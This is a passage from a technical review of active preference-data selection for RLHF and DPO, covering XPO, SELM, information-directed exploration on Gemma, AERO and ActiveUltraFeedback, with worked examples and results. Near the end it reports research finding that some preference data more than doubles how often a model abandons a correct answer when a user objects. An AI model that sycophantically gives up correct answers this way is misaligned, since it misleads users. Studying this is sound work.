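The experiment supports the distinction. Double Thompson sampling chose the best responses during data collection, and pure uncertainty chose the worst. But on new prompts, the language model trained with SEA's rule did best, followed by the one trained with pure uncertainty and then the one trained with double Thompson sampling.

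Double Thompson sampling far outperformed infomax in the Gemini Nano experiment, where the labels trained only a reward model. In SEA, the same comparisons train both the reward model and the language model. Liu and colleagues point out that two similarly good responses produce only a small DPO update, so a rule that works well for training a reward model may work poorly for collecting DPO data.

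### Optimism in place of an ensemble

XPO relies on optimism instead of an ensemble or uncertainty estimates. Among the explanations that fit the labels, the model acts on the one with the highest predicted reward. If the prediction is correct, the model has found a good response, and if not, a labeler rejects the response and the model learns from that.

For each prompt, the current model writes one response and the reference model writes another, ỹ. After a labeler compares them, training minimizes

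loss = DPO loss + α × the sum of log π(ỹ | x),

where the DPO loss is

−the sum of log sigmoid(β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)]).

α sets the amount of optimism. The extra term is smaller when the model gives the reference model's responses a low probability. Because the probabilities of all responses add up to 1, lowering these probabilities raises others, and the model starts to write responses that the reference model rarely would. The DPO loss limits the change, since the model still has to predict the labels.

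The implicit reward links XPO to optimism. For the best possible model, the reward minus β log(π / π_ref) is the same for every response to a prompt, and equals the highest value achievable on that prompt after subtracting the penalty. Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model writes ỹ half the time. A model that also writes ỹ half the time implies that this highest value equals the reward of ỹ. A model that writes ỹ 10% of the time implies a value 0.16 higher, which is possible only if better responses exist. If both models fit the labels equally well, XPO favors the second.

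#### What the guarantee requires

Xie and colleagues prove that XPO's shortfall from the best model shrinks in proportion to 1/√T for T labels, apart from logarithmic factors. The main condition, which they call coverability, is that there is a single distribution over responses such that no model that training might produce gives any response more than C times its probability under that distribution. The number of labels needed grows in proportion to C. The distribution doesn't have to be the reference model, so the guarantee holds even if the reference model almost never writes the best response. In the example with two responses, C is at most 2.

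The theorem also assumes that people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the best model is among those training can reach, and that each round of training finds the exact minimum of the loss. The last assumption is hard to meet because the optimism term makes the loss non-convex. Xie and colleagues expect the minimum to be harder to find as β shrinks, which is also when exploration matters most.

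The number of labels in the guarantee grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards. Doubling the range from 2 points to 4 multiplies the number of labels by at least e^8, or nearly 3,000. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, argue that this growth reflects a weakness of such methods, not just a loose proof. If the reference model's response scores 0, a response that scores 4 beats it 98.2% of the time and one that scores 5 beats it 99.3% of the time. Telling those two apart through comparisons with the reference response takes roughly a hundred times as many labels as comparing them directly.

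Xie and colleagues report that letting the current model write both responses can fail to explore enough when β is small. Chen and colleagues keep a fixed opponent for a while and then replace it with the newly trained model, so the opponent improves too. They also base the bonus on the probability of beating the opponent instead of on the reward. The number of labels in their guarantee grows only polynomially with the reward range.

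#### Self-exploring language models

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Exploring Language Models*, independently arrived at nearly the same loss. They added a bonus to the reward model's training objective for the highest reward the model assigns to any response. If two reward models fit the labels equally well, training then favors the one that assigns a higher reward to some response nobody has judged. Replacing the reward with DPO's implicit reward turns this bonus into a term like XPO's. Their method, SELM, uses the ranker to compare a new response with two existing ones, and trains on the best and worst of the three.

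Both methods need only slightly more computation than DPO, but their measured gains are small. Xie and colleagues trained a Llama-3-8B model for three rounds with labels from a preference model, then tested its chat responses on two benchmarks. XPO scored 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 27.3% for the same training without optimism, and 27.2% on Arena-Hard, compared with 24.9%. Xie and colleagues warn that different random seeds can shift these scores by 3 to 4 points, so either gain could be due to chance.

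### Choosing the prompt as well

Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, which they revised in 2025, apply optimism to prompts as well as responses. They estimate uncertainty with dropout, and the spread of its predictions gives an upper and a lower estimate of how likely each response is to beat one from the original fine-tuned model. The value of a prompt is

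the highest upper estimate of any response − the highest lower estimate of any response.

Consider two prompts with two responses each:

| | First response | Second response | Value of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.30 to 0.90 | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.10 to 0.70 | 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 |

The rule picks prompt 1 because the uncertain response on prompt 2 cannot be the best, since even its upper estimate is below 0.90. A rule based only on width would treat the two prompts alike, because each has one response with an interval 0.6 wide. A labeler then compares the response that has the highest upper estimate with a random response from the original model, the kind of opponent that Chen and colleagues criticize.

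Mehta and colleagues tested the method with GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3-8B on dialogue, Reddit answers, haiku and quiz questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the labeler. It generally did better than picking prompts and responses at random, especially late in training. The researchers call the results somewhat noisy because they could not run many repeats. They also changed how both prompts and responses were chosen, so these tests don't isolate the effect of prompt selection. Choosing the prompt did help in a small artificial problem where they tested it separately. Dropout is another reason for caution, because it was the only one of five ways of estimating uncertainty for which active selection didn't help in Zhou and Biyik's control tasks.

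### Bonuses and unfamiliar text

Most text that a language model rarely writes is rare because it is bad. XPO's extra term lowers the probability of responses the reference model writes, but it doesn't control which responses become more likely instead. The reference model almost never writes garbled responses, so the term almost never lowers their probability. If nobody has labeled similar responses, the DPO loss may not lower it either.

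Even without a bonus, DPO always moves some probability to text that the reference model writes less often. This is because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the average implicit reward of the reference model's responses starts at zero and must fall as soon as the model changes. They argue that their bonus makes this shift more selective, and prove that it lowers the probability of responses with a low implicit reward. But the implicit reward is the model's own estimate, so it can be high for an odd response that no labeler has seen.

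The other reply is that labelers will reject odd text and the next round of training will correct the model. This works, but each correction uses up a label. SEA has less of this problem because it only chooses among 20 responses that the current model wrote without any bonus for rarity.

In practice, keeping the bonus small limits the damage. Zhang and colleagues found that SELM became less effective when α was too large. With a very small α, it was almost identical to iterative DPO, which repeats DPO in rounds with newly written responses. In *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, Li, Oh and Li (2025) got stable results when the bonus was between a millionth and a hundredth of the main loss, and worse results when it was larger.

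Li and colleagues also raise the opposite objection, that the bonus in its basic theoretical form doesn't cause exploration. That form favors reward models with a higher maximum penalized value. Adding a constant to every score raises that maximum, so the bonus can grow without making unfamiliar responses more likely. The loss used in XPO and SELM avoids this problem because it depends on how likely the language model is to write the reference model's responses, which adding a constant doesn't change. Li and colleagues accept that these practical versions explore, and they derive a wider family of bonuses that also do.

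Their tests give some evidence that exploring rarer text does not generally lower quality. With their bonuses, a Llama-3-8B model wrote more responses to which the reference model assigned low probability. It scored 68.4% to 71.0% on a set of math problems not used in training, compared with 67.6% for iterative DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, two of the three bonuses raised the score and one lowered it. However, average scores like these could miss an occasional bizarre response.

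### How much of the gain comes from training online

Ordinary online DPO, without active exploration, beat offline DPO in all of the SEA experiments. The results for SELM can be split in a similar way. Its score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 8.0% for the initial Zephyr model to 24.3%. One round of DPO on existing comparisons accounts for 7.4 points of this gain, three more rounds with newly written responses add 6.8, and optimism adds the last 2.1.

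Li and colleagues tested several bonuses in the same three-round training process, with the same prompts and simulated labeler. The comparison included VPO, another method that adds optimism to DPO. The table shows how often each trained model beat the model it started from.

| Method | Mistral-Instruct-v0.3 | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO, no bonus | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| SELM | 77.6% | 74.2% |
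| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% |
| VPO | 78.6% | 71.6% |
| The three new bonuses | 79.7% to 81.0% | 74.3% to 75.0% |

None of the three older methods beat plain iterative DPO by more than 1.3 points. VPO gained only 0.2 points on one model, and the other two methods each did worse than iterative DPO on at least one model. The new bonuses improved on iterative DPO by 1.2 to 2.6 points. Someone who starts with offline training would probably gain more from switching to online training than from adding any of these bonuses.

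The gain was larger when good answers were rare. Li and colleagues took about 17,000 mathematics problems and removed those that Qwen2.5-7B could solve within two attempts, leaving 12,000. A model trained on these with DPO alone solved 56.9% of test problems in at least one of 16 attempts, averaged over three benchmarks. Adding any of the three bonuses raised this to between 61.9% and 62.8%. This fits the theory that exploration matters most when the model seldom writes the best response. But a model that varies its answers more is more likely to be right at least once in 16 attempts, even if its typical answer is no better. And because a program checked the answers during training, odd text was never scored as a good solution.

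SEA is the strongest evidence that exploration improves online training, because it needed fewer labels than online DPO run in the same software. The comparison used only one summarization task, with simulated labels. The 2026 Google DeepMind system, which similarly trains an ensemble and a language model together, was tested on a wider range of prompts.

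## Information-directed exploration with a Gemma model

Asghari and colleagues built the 2026 Google DeepMind system on a model with about nine billion parameters from Gemma, a family of Google language models with public weights. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* reports that their method, information-directed exploration, needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match ordinary offline RLHF with 200,000. The method selects comparisons using infomax, which had performed worse than double Thompson sampling when Dwaracherla and colleagues compared the two on Gemini Nano.

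The change of setting may explain why infomax did well this time. Gemini Nano stayed fixed while the reward model learned, so infomax could keep selecting poor responses for labeling. Gemma is trained along with its reward model, and its candidate responses improve as it learns. In the SEA experiments, too, labels chosen purely for uncertainty produced a better language model than double Thompson sampling did. None of the four algorithms that Asghari and colleagues compared used double Thompson sampling, which might still have done better here.

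### One round of 64 comparisons

The reward model has a main head, which gives the system's best estimate of a response's reward, and an ensemble of 100 members, which estimates the uncertainty. Both use the same backbone. One round of training goes as follows:

1. The current language model writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. For each prompt, the ensemble picks one pair of responses, and a preference simulator labels it.
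3. The main head and the backbone train on the 64 new labels.
4. The members train on the same labels, with the backbone frozen.
5. The language model trains on the main head's rewards, using the labeled pair for each prompt and the pair with the highest and lowest rewards.
6. The language model writes 16 responses to each of 64 new prompts and trains on the two best and two worst by reward. This step uses no labels.

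At this rate, 20,000 labels are enough for about 310 rounds. Each round produces 2,048 responses, or 32 for every label, so the system saves labels partly by using more computation.

Step 3 removes one limit of the Gemini Nano experiment, in which the backbone never changed. If labelers care about something that the backbone represents poorly, their labels can now improve the backbone, which gives the members better features.

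### Random networks that never train

Each member adds the outputs of two small networks. One has two layers of 256 units, starts with random weights and never changes. The other has two layers of 1,024 units and learns from the labels. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer introduced this design in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to keep agents exploring when they had not yet found any reward. Without any reward, every member of an ordinary ensemble may learn to predict zero everywhere, even for places the agent has never visited. The members then agree, which gives the agent no reason to visit those places.

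A fixed random network prevents this, as it does in the epinet for BERT. Training cancels its effect only where there are data, so the members still differ everywhere else.

Suppose responses have two features and an ensemble has three members. The labels show that the first feature is worth 2 points, but no one has labeled a comparison between responses that differ in the second. For simplicity, the trained networks are linear and start at zero.

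| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights for the two features | 0.5 and 1.2 | −0.8 and −0.9 | 0.3 and 0.2 |
| Learned weights | 1.5 and 0 | 2.8 and 0 | 1.7 and 0 |
| Sum | 2.0 and 1.2 | 2.0 and −0.9 | 2.0 and 0.2 |
| Prediction if only the first feature differs, by 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Prediction if only the second feature differs, by 1 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

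The variance is zero for the familiar comparison and 0.038 for the unfamiliar one, so infomax sends the unfamiliar one to a labeler. Without the random networks, all three members would give the second feature a weight of zero and predict 0.5 for that comparison. Once labels on the second feature arrive, the trained networks learn to cancel the random weights on that feature too, and the disagreement disappears.

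Dropout lacks this last property. Osband and colleagues prove that, at a fixed dropout rate, the spread of a dropout model's predictions is the same whether each training example appears once or a thousand times.

#### How random networks relate to anchoring

A penalty anchored each Gemini Nano head to its own random starting weights, instead of using a separate random network. For a linear model, this is equivalent to adding a learned correction to a fixed random network and pulling the correction's weights towards zero. Osband and colleagues prove that in this linear case, with squared error and the right random noise added to the training outcomes, either method produces exact samples from the Bayesian posterior, which is the distribution of plausible weights given the data.

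The equivalence breaks down in deep networks, and fixed random networks did much better than anchoring in the paper's reinforcement learning tests. The paper suggests two reasons. First, a deep network has a huge number of weights but few outputs, so it makes sense to express prior uncertainty through the outputs. Second, starting weights also affect how well a network trains, and using a separate random network lets developers choose starting weights that help training.

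The exact result doesn't cover Gemma's reward model, which is nonlinear and learns from choices. All 100 members also share one backbone. If the backbone produces nearly the same features for a correct answer and a subtly wrong one, the random networks score them nearly the same, and the members won't disagree about the pair.

### Choosing one of 120 pairs

Sixteen responses make 120 pairs, and infomax sends the simulator the pair for which the 100 members' predictions have the highest variance. The members are small compared with the backbone, so scoring the 16 responses with all 100 members takes little more computation than scoring them with one.

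Asghari and colleagues illustrate the rule with a prompt that asks whether a remark about the water in lettuce and cucumbers is negative or positive. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." These mean the same thing, so each member scores them almost equally and predicts about 0.5. Least confidence could easily choose this pair for that reason, but a label would give the reward model no information about which answer is right. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", which are different answers.

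These examples show less about learned uncertainty than they might seem to, because Asghari and colleagues chose the pairs with the initial reward model, before it had received any labels. The ensemble members differed only because of their random weights. If the members were random linear functions, the variance of the difference between two responses' scores would be proportional to the squared distance between the responses' features. So before training, the rule mostly selects pairs of responses that the backbone represents very differently. This helps avoid pairs of paraphrases, but a distance measure could do the same without an ensemble.

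The other example is a reading exercise about a 1933 order against hoarding gold. Both responses in the highest-variance pair give the same main reason for the order, that it freed the US Federal Reserve to increase the money supply. They differ mainly in form: one uses a bulleted list, and the other quotes and paraphrases the article in prose. A label on this pair might teach the reward model more about style than about correctness.

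The system labels one pair for every prompt, even if all 16 responses are paraphrases. Asghari and colleagues list prompt selection as future work.

### What the tenfold saving includes

The experiment compared four ways of training the same Gemma model. Offline RLHF collects all the labels before training, while periodic RLHF alternates between collecting and training. Online RLHF updates the language model and the reward model after every 64 labels, and has the simulator compare two responses picked at random from the 16. Information-directed exploration adds the ensemble and uses it to choose the pair. Asghari and colleagues measured each model's win rate against the fine-tuned model that training started from.

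All three alternatives did much better than offline RLHF, and information-directed exploration did best. The tenfold saving in labels compares the best method with the worst, so it combines the benefit of training online with the benefit of choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement. The effect of ensemble disagreement is the gap between the two online curves, which is smaller than tenfold because online RLHF with random pairs already beats offline RLHF. At a given win rate, the two savings multiply. For example, if online RLHF with random pairs needed a third as many labels as offline RLHF, selection would account for the remaining factor of about 3.3.

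Even this gap may not come entirely from choosing better pairs. Online RLHF uses a linear reward head, while the main head in information-directed exploration has two hidden layers of 1,024 units. The effect of this difference may be small, since a wider reward network did not noticeably improve predictions on Gemini Nano, but the random-pair system with the larger head would be a fairer baseline. The labeled pairs are also used directly to train the language model, so pairs with clearly different responses could improve it even if they helped the reward model no more than random pairs do.

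Asghari and colleagues also show answers from the models at the two extremes of their comparison, the offline model and the one trained with information-directed exploration. In a multiple-choice question, someone walks at 10 km/h and would have covered 20 km more at 14 km/h, and the models must work out how far the person walked. The offline model made an algebra mistake, arrived at 33.33 km and concluded that none of the options was correct. The other model reasoned that the extra 4 km/h takes 5 hours to add 20 km, and correctly answered 50 km. Asghari and colleagues chose this example because it was simple and extreme, so it doesn't show how often the models differ like this.

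#### The affirmative nudge

Online training worked only after Asghari and colleagues fixed a common problem in RLHF, in which the language model improves for a while and then gets much worse. They did this by adding a small positive number, which they call the affirmative nudge, to every training signal.

The language model learns through a variation of REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. It multiplies a signal s by the gradient of log π(y | x), the direction that makes response y more likely. A positive signal raises the response's probability and a negative one lowers it. With a nudge of ε, the update becomes

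(s + ε) × gradient of log π(y | x).

Without the nudge, training can make both responses in a pair less likely. Suppose two responses have signals of 0.3 and −0.3, so the updates increase only the difference between their log-probabilities. If both start with a probability of 0.10, training might change these to 0.08 and 0.02. The better response is now four times as likely as the worse one, as intended, but the lost probability of 0.10 has gone to other responses, which may be bad. Probabilities of 0.16 and 0.04 would have the same ratio without this loss, and the nudge favors that outcome because it rewards raising both.

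A constant like this would cancel out on average if every response were a random sample from the current model, because the average gradient of log π would then be zero. It may not cancel here, because the system trains on the responses with the highest and lowest rewards. The nudge is the same for every response, so it doesn't encourage exploration the way optimism bonuses do.

### Projecting a thousandfold saving

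Asghari and colleagues expect their system to match, with a million labels, what offline RLHF would achieve with a billion. They did not run either experiment. The projection comes from fitting the win rates of both methods with the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b),

where n is the number of labels. The curve passes through 50% when n equals a, and b determines how quickly the remaining losses shrink. Write "on" for information-directed exploration and "off" for offline RLHF. The two win rates are equal when

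(n_off / a_off)^(−b_off) = (n_on / a_on)^(−b_on),

which gives

n_off = a_off × (n_on / a_on)^(b_on / b_off).

If b_on is larger than b_off, the saving n_off / n_on keeps growing as a power of n_on. Between the published measured saving and the projected one, n_on rises 50-fold, from 20,000 to 1 million, and n_off rises 5,000-fold, from 200,000 to 1 billion. This implies that b_on / b_off is about log 5,000 / log 50, or 2.2. If offline RLHF needed 1,000 times as many labels to halve its losses, information-directed exploration would need only about 24 times as many to halve its own.

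Small errors in the fit have large effects at this distance. Suppose both curves still match the measured tenfold saving at 20,000 labels, but the true b_off is different from the fitted one:

| True b_off | Offline labels needed to match 1 million online | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 10% higher | 460 million | 460-fold |
| As fitted | 1 billion | 1,000-fold |
| 10% lower | 2.6 billion | 2,600-fold |

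The shape of the curve is a bigger assumption. The formula has both win rates approach 100% given enough labels. If information-directed exploration instead stopped improving at a level that offline RLHF reaches with 10 million labels, the saving at a million labels would be only tenfold, and it would shrink as more labels were added.

People could never check the billion-label half of the comparison. At the five minutes per label that Gleave and Irving assumed for comparing summaries, a billion labels would take more than 40,000 years of full-time work. The tenfold saving was measured, so it is much stronger evidence than the thousandfold one.

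### One simulator as labeler and judge

The preference simulator is a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human comparisons. It supplied every label and calculated every win rate. If the simulator overrates long answers, a language model that learns to write longer ones gets a higher win rate, and a method that learns the simulator's preferences faster also learns this mistake faster. The difference between the methods might be smaller if people judged the answers.

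Human labels could also reduce the saving. In Zhou and Biyik's control tasks, active selection with an ensemble beat random selection only when the labels were simulated.

A review in the newsletter The Weekly Salt, *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, reaches a similar judgement. It considers the saving within the simulator solid but doubts that the projected trend would hold with real annotators, other prompt mixtures or stronger base models. As of early December 2026, no independent group appears to have repeated the experiment.

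#### A related test on open models

The closest thing to an outside check is a different method with the same basic components. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) combined an ensemble of reward models with online DPO on two Llama models and one Qwen model. It used general instructions as prompts and another reward model as the labeler. It also addresses prompt selection, which Asghari and colleagues left for later.

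For each prompt, the current language model writes 20 responses and each member votes for its favorite. If a share q_j of the members votes for response j, the vote entropy is

−the sum over responses of q_j log q_j.

With ten members and natural logarithms, a vote of 9 to 1 has an entropy of 0.33, and a vote split 4, 3 and 3 has an entropy of 1.09. AERO divides the prompts in a batch into high-entropy and low-entropy groups, using a technique first developed to separate light from dark parts of an image. Prompts in the high group go to the labeler. For the low group, the ensemble itself labels the pair on which its average prediction is most confident. These labels train only the language model, because training the ensemble on its own labels would reinforce its mistakes.

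The cutoff depends on the other prompts in the batch, so the ensemble can label some prompts even at the start, when it has learned very little.

AERO also discards pairs for which the members' average entropy is above 0.6, out of a maximum of 0.69. This removes pairs of paraphrases, such as "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." But members may also all predict 0.5 because they lack data, as with the tax question in the first section, and the filter would discard that comparison too.

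Singhal and colleagues compared AERO with ordinary online DPO, SEA and COPO, which gives the language model a bonus for responses unlike those it has already produced. With the same number of labels, AERO had the highest win rates on the two smaller models, which have 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. Its lead was smallest over SEA, which also beat online DPO, extending SEA's earlier success on Reddit summaries to general instructions. However, both SEA and AERO train the language model on some labels from the ensemble, so their choice of comparisons may not explain all of their lead over online DPO.

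The paper also tests the models on AlpacaEval 2, whose judge had no part in training. It describes AERO's results there as competitive, which is weaker than its claim about win rates under the reward model that supplied the labels. The experiment on the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, used only one random seed.

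## Selection rules compared on a pool of thirty models

Double Thompson sampling worked well with Gemini Nano and infomax worked well with Gemma, but these results come from different systems. Melikidze and colleagues tested both rules in one pipeline, ActiveUltraFeedback, along with seven other ways of choosing a pair of responses. Both were worse than random selection at producing comparisons for DPO. Two new rules, designed to pick responses that differ greatly in quality, did much better.

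### How the pipeline works

The aim is to build a dataset for training other models. In each round, the pipeline processes 64 prompts:

1. Thirty open-weight models from 12 families, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, answer every prompt.
2. An ensemble of 20 small reward heads on a frozen backbone scores the responses.
3. A selection rule picks two of the thirty.
4. A language model, Qwen 3 235B, acts as the judge. It scores both responses, and the higher score wins.
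5. The heads train on the labels collected so far.

The heads are built and anchored the same way as on Gemini Nano. The backbone is an existing 4-billion-parameter reward model, so its features already reflect preferences before labeling begins.

The judge rates truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following from 1 to 5. For each rating, the pipeline averages the five possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each, so 60% on a 4 and 40% on a 5 count as 4.4. This makes ties very rare. Letting the judge reason first made it overconfident. For 88% of prompts, it put all its probability on a single score for every rating, and its agreement with the dataset's existing labels fell from 76.7% to 73.5%.

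The main experiment used about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, with one labeled pair of responses per prompt. For each selection rule, Melikidze and colleagues trained Tülu 3 8B, an open model that had only been through supervised fine-tuning, on the comparisons the rule chose. They trained it once with DPO and once as a reward model separate from the ensemble.

### Five rules based on confidence intervals

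As in *RewardUQ*, each response has an interval from low = r − βu to high = r + βu, where r and u are the mean and standard deviation of the heads' scores. Here β is 1 or 2. For responses j and k, the bounds on the probability that the judge prefers j are

p_high(j, k) = sigmoid(high_j − low_k),

p_low(j, k) = sigmoid(low_j − high_k).

The rules use these quantities as follows:

- **Infomax** picks the pair with the largest p_high − p_low, which is the widest interval for the preference probability.
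- **Double Thompson sampling** draws a random score for each response from its interval and takes the response with the highest draw. It then redraws until a different response comes out highest.
- **MaxMinLCB** picks the response j for which the smallest p_low(j, k) over all opponents k is largest. It pairs j with the opponent that produces this smallest value.
- **Double reverse Thompson sampling** takes the response with the highest score in one random draw and the response with the lowest score in another.
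- **DeltaUCB** picks the pair with the largest p_high(j, k). This normally pairs the response whose interval reaches highest with the one whose interval reaches lowest.

Infomax and double Thompson sampling use intervals here, whereas the versions on Gemini Nano used each head's predictions directly. Offsets between heads can widen these intervals even when the heads agree on how much better one response is. If one head scores two responses 3 and 1, and another scores them 1 and −1, the intervals with β = 1 allow any preference probability from 0.50 to 0.98. The penalty that keeps scores near zero reduces this problem, but a poor result for interval-based infomax is still weaker evidence against selecting by ensemble disagreement than a poor result for the direct version would be.

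#### One prompt with four responses

Take four responses and set β to 1:

| Response | Average score | Uncertainty | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 to 2.3 |
| B | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.4 to 2.2 |
| C | −0.5 | 1.2 | −1.7 to 0.7 |
| D | −1.5 | 0.9 | −2.4 to −0.6 |

Infomax picks C and D. The probability that the judge prefers C to D could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.96, a width of 0.71. The next widest interval, for A and B, has a width of 0.33.

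Double Thompson sampling always compares A with B, because every draw for A or B is at least 1.4 and every draw for C or D is at most 0.7. MaxMinLCB also picks A and B.

DeltaUCB picks A and D because A could score as high as 2.3 and D as low as −2.4. Double reverse Thompson sampling makes the same choice about 64% of the time. Otherwise it replaces A with B, D with C, or both, so it occasionally tests whether the ensemble's ordering is wrong.

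### Results for DPO and for reward models

The table includes four baselines that don't use the ensemble. "Best of four" follows the original UltraFeedback recipe, in which the judge scores four random responses and the best one is paired with one of the others. In "Best and worst", the judge scores all thirty responses. The Qwen pairing always uses the response from Qwen 3 32B as the preferred one and the response from Qwen 3 0.6B as the rejected one, so it needs no labels.

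The DPO column averages gains on four benchmarks: GSM8K for mathematics, IFEval for instruction following, TruthfulQA for avoiding common falsehoods, and AlpacaEval 2 for chat. Before this training, the model averaged 0.506 on them and scored 0.290 on RewardBench 2, the test for reward models. The last two columns give the judge's average scores for the selected responses.

| Rule | Responses judged per prompt | Gain after DPO | Gain on RewardBench 2 | Preferred response | Rejected response |
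|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 2 | +0.046 | +0.278 | 4.52 | 3.56 |
| Best of four | 4 | +0.036 | +0.287 | 4.75 | 3.81 |
| Best and worst | 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 | 4.93 | 1.61 |
| Qwen pairing | 0 | +0.137 | +0.100 | 4.55 | 2.92 |
| Infomax | 2 | +0.016 | +0.297 | 3.67 | 3.16 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | +0.023 | +0.224 | 4.86 | 4.58 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | +0.016 | +0.230 | 4.86 | 4.68 |
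| Double reverse Thompson sampling | 2 | +0.127 | +0.312 | 4.75 | 1.97 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | +0.120 | +0.339 | 4.71 | 2.11 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.008 after DPO and 0.02 on RewardBench 2 as significant. By this standard, infomax did about as well as random selection for training a reward model, but clearly worse for DPO. Double Thompson sampling did worse for both.

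AlpacaEval 2 strongly affects the DPO averages because gains on it were much bigger than on the other benchmarks. Without it, double reverse Thompson sampling gained 0.083, the Qwen pairing 0.077, DeltaUCB 0.067 and random selection 0.036. The new rules still beat random selection, but the Qwen pairing no longer comes first.

The DPO results were similar on three other prompt collections, the largest with 272,000 prompts. Both new rules gained at least twice as much as random selection on every collection, while infomax and double Thompson sampling always gained less.

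### Why a quality gap helps DPO

The new rules build on *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), which proposes an explanation for why models can learn from responses worse than their own. Its hypothesis is that the difference in quality between two responses can be enough to improve a model, even if imitating the better one would make the model worse.

In one experiment, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. Fine-tuning on responses with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81, because the model learned the direction of the difference and went far past both examples. In a more practical test, training Tülu 3 8B to prefer responses from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one raised its average over 11 benchmarks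 from 57.2 to 63.4. The official Tülu 3 data, which came from much larger models and a GPT-4o judge, gave 63.0.

A formula from Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, shows why contrast matters. If preferred and rejected responses come independently from distributions π_w and π_l, the model that minimizes the DPO loss is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × [π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x)]^(1/β),

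where β is now DPO's penalty strength. Suppose the only relevant property is whether an answer is correct, the reference model is correct half the time, and β is 1. If 90% of preferred answers and 85% of rejected ones are correct, the trained model is correct 61% of the time. If only 30% of the rejected answers are correct, it reaches 95%. The preferred answers are equally good in both cases.

Double Thompson sampling is close to the first case. It was designed to find the best option through comparisons, and it found excellent responses but compared them with others almost as good. Such comparisons helped on Gemini Nano, where the reward model only had to find the best response.

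Infomax's preferred responses scored 3.67 on average, below the 4.04 average for all responses in the randomly selected pairs. Melikidze and colleagues explain that large recent models earn high scores so reliably that the ensemble's scores for their responses have little uncertainty. Small older models sometimes answer well but often fail, so the scores for their responses are more uncertain and infomax tends to select them. With Gemma, every candidate came from the model in training, so infomax could not select responses from a much weaker model.

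Pan and colleagues argue that the quality of the preferred response matters most in DPO and the rejected response matters much less. That fits infomax's failure but not the difference between double Thompson sampling and its reversed version, whose preferred responses were slightly worse. The two accounts are compatible if the rejected response matters mainly when it is too close to the preferred one. Pan and colleagues agree that DPO can learn little from such pairs.

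The size of the gap does not fully explain the gains either. Across 21 pairings of Qwen 2.5 models, Geng and colleagues found that gains rose until the gap reached about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then leveled off. Random selection has a gap of 0.96 in the table, but its gain after DPO was small. The two measurements use different judges, and a judge always puts the higher score first, which creates a gap even between two equally good models.

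Infomax's pairs can still be useful for training a reward model, which has to rank many kinds of responses, including mediocre ones. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that variety matters more than a quality gap for this purpose. The earlier argument for labeling near-ties also concerns predicting preferences rather than tuning a language model. In their early experiments, a more accurate reward model didn't always produce better DPO data. One scored 0.839 on RewardBench 2, well above the judge's 0.744, but its labels made the tuned models much worse.

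### What the Qwen pairing leaves out

The Qwen pairing gave the best average after DPO but by far the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor reward model to a lack of variety, since the same two models write every pair.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, describe a more specific mechanism. If one model uses some feature of style with probability p₁ and the other with probability p₂, that feature alone predicts the label with accuracy

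½ + ½ × |p₁ − p₂|.

A reward model can fit many of the labels by learning to recognize which model wrote the response. For example, if the large model writes bulleted lists 80% of the time and the small one 30%, lists alone predict 75% of the labels. In the data, the answer from Qwen 3 32B was longer than the one from Qwen 3 0.6B in 81% of pairs. Adding more pairs doesn't help, because every pair has the same bias.

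Their DPO results were also much worse. They regenerated the dataset for OLMo 2 1B with several fixed pairs of models. Training on the original data, which had responses from many models and a judge's labels, raised the average over four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while training on fixed pairs lowered it by 0.1 on average. Drawing responses from nine models without a judge improved on fixed pairs for three of the four models they trained. The starting models and prompts differ from those in ActiveUltraFeedback, so the Qwen pairing's first place in ActiveUltraFeedback may not carry over to other projects.

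Benchmarks can also miss side effects. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. Training Tülu 3 8B, the starting model in ActiveUltraFeedback, on the Qwen pairing more than doubled this rate, while the official dataset of judged responses slightly lowered it. Almost none of the training examples involve a user correcting the model. Qwen 3 32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen 3 0.6B, and the trained model seems to learn this difference from responses that look harmless.

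The new selection rules might have the same side effect. They usually prefer a strong model's response to a weak model's, and Blank and colleagues found that larger models tend to give in more often. They also found that, when many models supply the responses, how often the trained model gives in is related to the difference between the preferred and rejected sources. Nobody appears to have tested this on data from DeltaUCB or double reverse Thompson sampling.

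### Label savings

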